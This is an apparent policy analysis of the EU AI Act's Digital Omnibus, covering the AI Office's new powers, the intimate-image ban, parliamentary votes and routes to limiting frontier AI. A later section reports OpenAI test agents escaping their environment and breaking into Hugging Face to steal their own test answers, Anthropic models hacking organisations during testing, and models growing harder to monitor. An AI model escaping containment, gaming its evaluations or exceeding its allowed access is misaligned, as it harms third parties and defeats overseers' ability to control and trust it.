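The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The Office now has sole authority over a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. For example, it supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model, while national authorities supervise an unrelated firm's product built on that model. The Office is also responsible for AI in the largest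 online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep control of some systems even when one company makes both the system and the model, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, policing, border control and finance.

For the systems it supervises, the Office can demand documents, order access, inspect a company's premises in the EU and seal them during the inspection. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding, or have a system withdrawn. It can also impose fines and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, so a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover could pay up to €5 million a day until it complied. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the Office. The Office is also responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before release. If a national authority asks it to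 act, it has four months to say whether it will. It may also set up an EU-level sandbox. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026).

The simplification law therefore strengthened the regulator of frontier developers. The Office may use what it collects in these investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include the systemic-risk duties, so an inspection of a chatbot could also produce evidence about the model behind it. Staffing is less certain, because the law entitles the Office to "adequate resources" without giving a figure, and the funding is subject to the EU's budget procedure. The Code's chairs had asked for 100 safety staff.

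### A new ban in a simplification law

After a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok, legislators also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also applies to anyone who uses a system to make such material.

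So the simplification agenda does not rule out new prohibitions. This ban took effect about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus without it. But it is a fairly weak precedent for limiting frontier AI, because the harm had already happened, the victims were identifiable, and few legitimate businesses depended on the banned product. Legislators also wrote in the preamble that the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical capabilities, and a cap on training would stop that development.

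### Critics on both sides

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, opposed reopening the Act, as did Amnesty International, BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory. Their most persuasive argument was that once the Act was reopened to change its dates, any other part of it could be cut too. Some people closer to the negotiations shared this worry. One was Kai Zenner, an aide to Axel Voss, who was among the MEPs who had protested against the draft Code. Zenner told Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to seem to abandon its plans at "just a little bit of opposition".

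The history of the Omnibus partly supports this. The Commission had proposed to amend the AI Act and a law on aviation safety. Legislators also amended the EU's machinery law. They exempted AI in machinery from most of the AI Act, and the Commission must instead write requirements for it under the machinery law by August 2028. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can skip parts of the high-risk rules because another product law protects people equally well.

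Lobbyists tried to extend the cuts to frontier models. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603310073*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for pausing the whole Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. It also supported a European Parliament amendment instructing national authorities to enforce the Act in the spirit of innovation, and proposed the same instruction for the AI Office. Neither the pause nor the instruction is in the final law.

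Legislators also reversed at least one of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems in high-risk areas that they consider exempt. Most governments wanted the requirement back, and only France openly supported dropping it, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*. The final law keeps it in a simpler form. Reopening the Act did lead to further cuts, but they affected products, not frontier models.

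The Commission told its critics that a delay would not change the Act's purpose. Henna Virkkunen argued in June 2025 that postponing parts of it would not mean wavering on implementation, and that companies needed legal certainty. Legislators likewise wrote in the preamble that the changes would not reduce protection. Once the requirements apply, they will provide largely the same protection as before. Until December 2027, however, people wrongly rejected by a hiring system will not have the protection that the original Act would have provided from August 2026.

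Other critics thought the changes too small. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called them "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. In the ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*, the Belgian MEP Assita Kanko saw "some progress" but not the clarity and flexibility that European AI companies needed.

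The Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It approved the final deal by a smaller margin, 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the final vote by political group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
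| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, although both welcomed the nudifier ban and most Greens voted for the deal. Renew and the three groups to the right of the European People's Party complained that the deal did not simplify enough, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Those three groups account for 135 of the 174 abstentions. The Patriots had tried to have the deal rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135. Most of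 the members who withheld their support therefore wanted deeper cuts, and they may get another chance in the Commission's planned broader review of EU digital law.

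## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI and the routes to a new limit

The Commission's power to enforce the frontier duties began on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus came into force. The first serious case for using that power had come in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

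### The Hugging Face break-in and the first enforcement steps

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI said the models did this to steal the answers to their own test. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also hacked into three organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

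Lawyers could argue either way about whether the AI Act covers such an escape. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. For that reason, the New York Times considered it unclear how the Act would be enforced in the case of the break-in, as Risto Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). (Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI.) The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but legislators were thinking of planned trials when they set that limit, not escapes.

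However, Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and loss of control and cyberattacks are two of the Code's four compulsory risks. Sol also appears to have been on the market already, since developers were comparing it with rival models on a coding leaderboard, and if so, the exemption hardly fits it. If the exemption is read broadly, the Act would not apply to any new model during the months when its developer knows least about what it can do.

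The date of the break-in is a smaller problem. OpenAI's duties already applied in July, but the article on fines did not yet, so a fine for the break-in itself would probably be challenged in court. The Commission can avoid that dispute by asking what the company does now, and has mostly done so.

By early September the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, the first reported use of its new powers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not confirm who received them. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, which Uuk summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*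 (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These are all requests for information, the lowest step of the Commission's powers. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not formally evaluated a model, let alone restricted one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted that the AI Office's choices in these first months would decide whether companies treated the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

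Staffing may explain some of the caution. The Next Web reported in July that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people, and the New York Times reported in late September that the Office's safety unit had about 40. The Code's chairs had asked for 100. In May, five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The EU also had difficulty getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which it sought for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. Since August, a company that blocks an evaluation has risked a fine, which should shorten such waits.

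Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". He was speaking as a parliamentarian, and the AI Office may have known earlier. The Code, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The incidents also weaken one argument for lighter rules. Draghi had asked regulators to judge models by their "demonstrated risks". Since July, agents that break out of a test and attack other companies have been a demonstrated risk, even if only real incidents count.

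### Von der Leyen's speech and the reactions

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging rival laboratories to "pace the frontier" by improving their models' capabilities more slowly. He also wanted them to accept outside evaluators on their premises and to ask Washington for an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. According to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed the same day, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

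Ursula von der Leyen took up the phrase four days later in her annual State of the Union speech. She warned of hacking by AI and of models that improve themselves, and said the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on these models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, quoted by Soares and Jahangir (2026) in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*.

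Von der Leyen promised something much more modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists the speech's initiatives, includes a meeting of the main laboratories to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". The companies would therefore decide how fast to go. She gave no date and named no companies, and it is unclear whether the meeting has taken place.

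In the same speech she argued that Europe can get the most value from frontier technology without developing it. A year earlier she had called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". Von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026) also presented her economic plan as "the logic of the Draghi and Letta reports" and said that 12 omnibus proposals were cutting companies' administrative burden by about €17 billion a year. She evidently saw no conflict between simplifying EU law and slowing frontier AI.

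Her claim about value removes one objection to a slowdown, because if Europe profits from using AI, it loses less when developers slow down. But the argument holds only if developers everywhere slow down, since a limit that applied only in Europe would leave European companies with worse models than their competitors.

Uuk told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had been "unusually direct" about the risks, but that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and a credible plan for a system that nobody can show to be under human control. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". It is fair to worry when a regulator takes its policy from the industry it regulates, although here the industry was asking for more restraint than the law imposes. Bram Vranken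 of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate. His charge describes the high-risk delay well but the frontier duties poorly, since the Omnibus did not change them.

Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, accepted that Europe need not win the race to build ever larger models, but said it needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantage in applying them. Supervision also requires technical depth, because a regulator without staff who understand frontier models has to take the developers' word for what the models can do.

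Members of the European Parliament were divided. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) cited sceptics who pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe. Voss belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, but he said in a podcast that the Commission was failing to keep pace with AI and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. He also complained that the Commission had neglected liability, meaning who pays when AI causes harm. The Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability law in 2025, and Uuk reported that other members of Parliament now want to add liability provisions to the AI Act.

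### What safety advocates ask of Brussels

The advocates' demands differ a good deal in how much new law they would need.

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the EU to enforce the Act and the Code fully, moving from information requests to evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Existing law allows nearly all of this, but it would take money, staff and a Commission willing to use its powers. The signatories' third request, that the EU back Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI, depends on other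 countries.

The red lines that Uuk wants would go further. A red line is a capability or behaviour that rules a model out whatever its developer thinks of the risk, a judgement the Code leaves to each company. Uuk's last point, about systems that nobody can show to be under human control, would also shift the burden of proof to the developer. The Commission is willing to do that in other areas. In the same speech, von der Leyen announced an EU Kids Act, covering social media and probably AI chatbots, and said that platforms "will have to prove that they are safe".

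The largest demand is for a ban or pause. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Russell signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had led the Code's working group on technical mitigation. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, also wants a prohibition on superintelligence, and PauseAI wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models. The AI Act lets developers build anything if they manage the risks well enough, and these campaigners want to remove that option. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so to give inspectors something to measure, a law would need a proxy such as training compute, or a warning sign such as AI that does most of the work of building its successor.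 A compute limit would need constant revision as developers learn to get more capability from each operation.

Russell's two signatures suggest that these groups are not rivals. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence can also want the AI Office to do its present job.

According to the November letter, its measures would benefit European companies. This is plausible for enforcement and verification. Most of the cost falls on American developers, while escaped agents could harm European companies, which can also choose a model with more confidence if somebody has checked the developer's claims. Virkkunen similarly argues that regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. A European cap on training is harder to defend on these grounds, because it would bind Mistral, and anyone hoping to catch up in the EU's new AI factories, before it slowed a laboratory in California.

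The EU can bind companies based elsewhere if they sell models in Europe, though the most common objection is that it cannot. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. Foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU. The objection is much stronger against a limit on development, since a company can train a model in Texas and keep it there.

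The EU could respond by making market access depend on a company's conduct, for example by barring every model from a company that exceeds a cap. The company might then leave if it expected to gain more from the larger model than from its European sales. A sales ban would do little about models whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, because copies would still circulate after the model was withdrawn. Washington would probably retaliate. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under its competition rules for digital markets.

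### Who would have to agree

The table lists the legal routes from the easiest to the hardest.

| Route | Who must agree | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing powers | The Commission | Restrict or withdraw a particular model in the EU |
| Revise the Code | The drafters and the Commission, then each company that signs | Set common risk tiers, tighten outside evaluation |
| Change the compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Change which models carry the heavier duties |
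| Add a prohibited practice | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Ban the sale or use of a type of AI system |
| Pass a new law | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Cap or license training in the EU, set conditions for market access |
| Conclude an international agreement | The Council and Parliament, and every other country that joins | Limit development outside the EU |

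Existing powers are the quickest route because the Commission can use them without a vote. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the national governments, before it evaluates a model, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a dangerous model. The Board and the panel were both at work by November. But the Commission has to make its case against one model at a time, and it needs evidence of a serious risk before it can ask for a model to be withdrawn.

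A revised Code could introduce something close to red lines. The drafters could replace each company's own tiers with common ones, such as a level of autonomous hacking at which development must stop until safeguards improve. They could also remove the exceptions to outside evaluation, which is much the same as what Amodei proposed for the industry. Companies would say, as they did in 2025, that the Code went beyond the Act, and some might refuse to sign, as Meta did. The chairs suggested a review about every two years, so the first would fall in mid-2027.

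Lowering the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations would make more companies test their models, but it would not cap training. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, and either can extend that period by another three. The pressure is to raise the threshold, given Draghi's complaint and the chairs' forecast of hundreds of covered models.

The "nudifier" ban showed that legislators can add a prohibited practice quickly, as it took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to the final law. Adding one requires a majority of votes in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, normally 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. But Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices, only forbids companies to sell or use certain AI systems, and does not forbid training a model. To stop a company from building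 superintelligence in a laboratory, legislators would have to add it to the list and also rewrite the exemption for research and development, which would otherwise still allow it.

A separate law could avoid this problem, but it would need the same majorities and take longer. The AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. Parliament can ask the Commission for a new proposal but cannot write one itself. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so even a strict law would probably not cover military laboratories.

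Only an agreement with other countries could limit what American and Chinese companies build at home, and the current proposals would not do that. Finland and Norway lead an initiative to create an international body that would monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU has backed it. Monitoring could provide the evidence for a later limit, much as inspections do in arms control. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, but The Next Web found that it gave few specifics.

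### Plans for 2027 and the American position

The New York Times found that the Commission had not decided by late September whether to tighten regulation, because doing so would put the EU at an economic and geopolitical disadvantage if other countries did not follow. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, mentions rogue AI agents that hack other systems in its opening paragraph, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. It proposes an AI plan for five industries, including health and advanced manufacturing, as well as support for European chips, data and computing power, and it promises further simplification of digital rules. None of these measures would limit frontier models. Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the Commission would prioritise adopting laws already under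 negotiation. This leaves little room for a new frontier law next year, though the first three routes do not depend on new legislation.

EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November and plan to return to the subject in February 2027. They can press the Commission to act but cannot pass a law themselves.

The US government opposed a global agreement throughout the year. President Trump called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Virkkunen acknowledged in the autumn that the US rejected international regulation because it feared harm to innovation, but said the EU would keep trying. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der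 Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, but that it would take time.

The election changes less than EU officials might hope, because the president negotiates treaties and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Congress can still regulate American developers directly, and some members proposed doing so before the election. Within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down those models. Trump could veto such a law, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.
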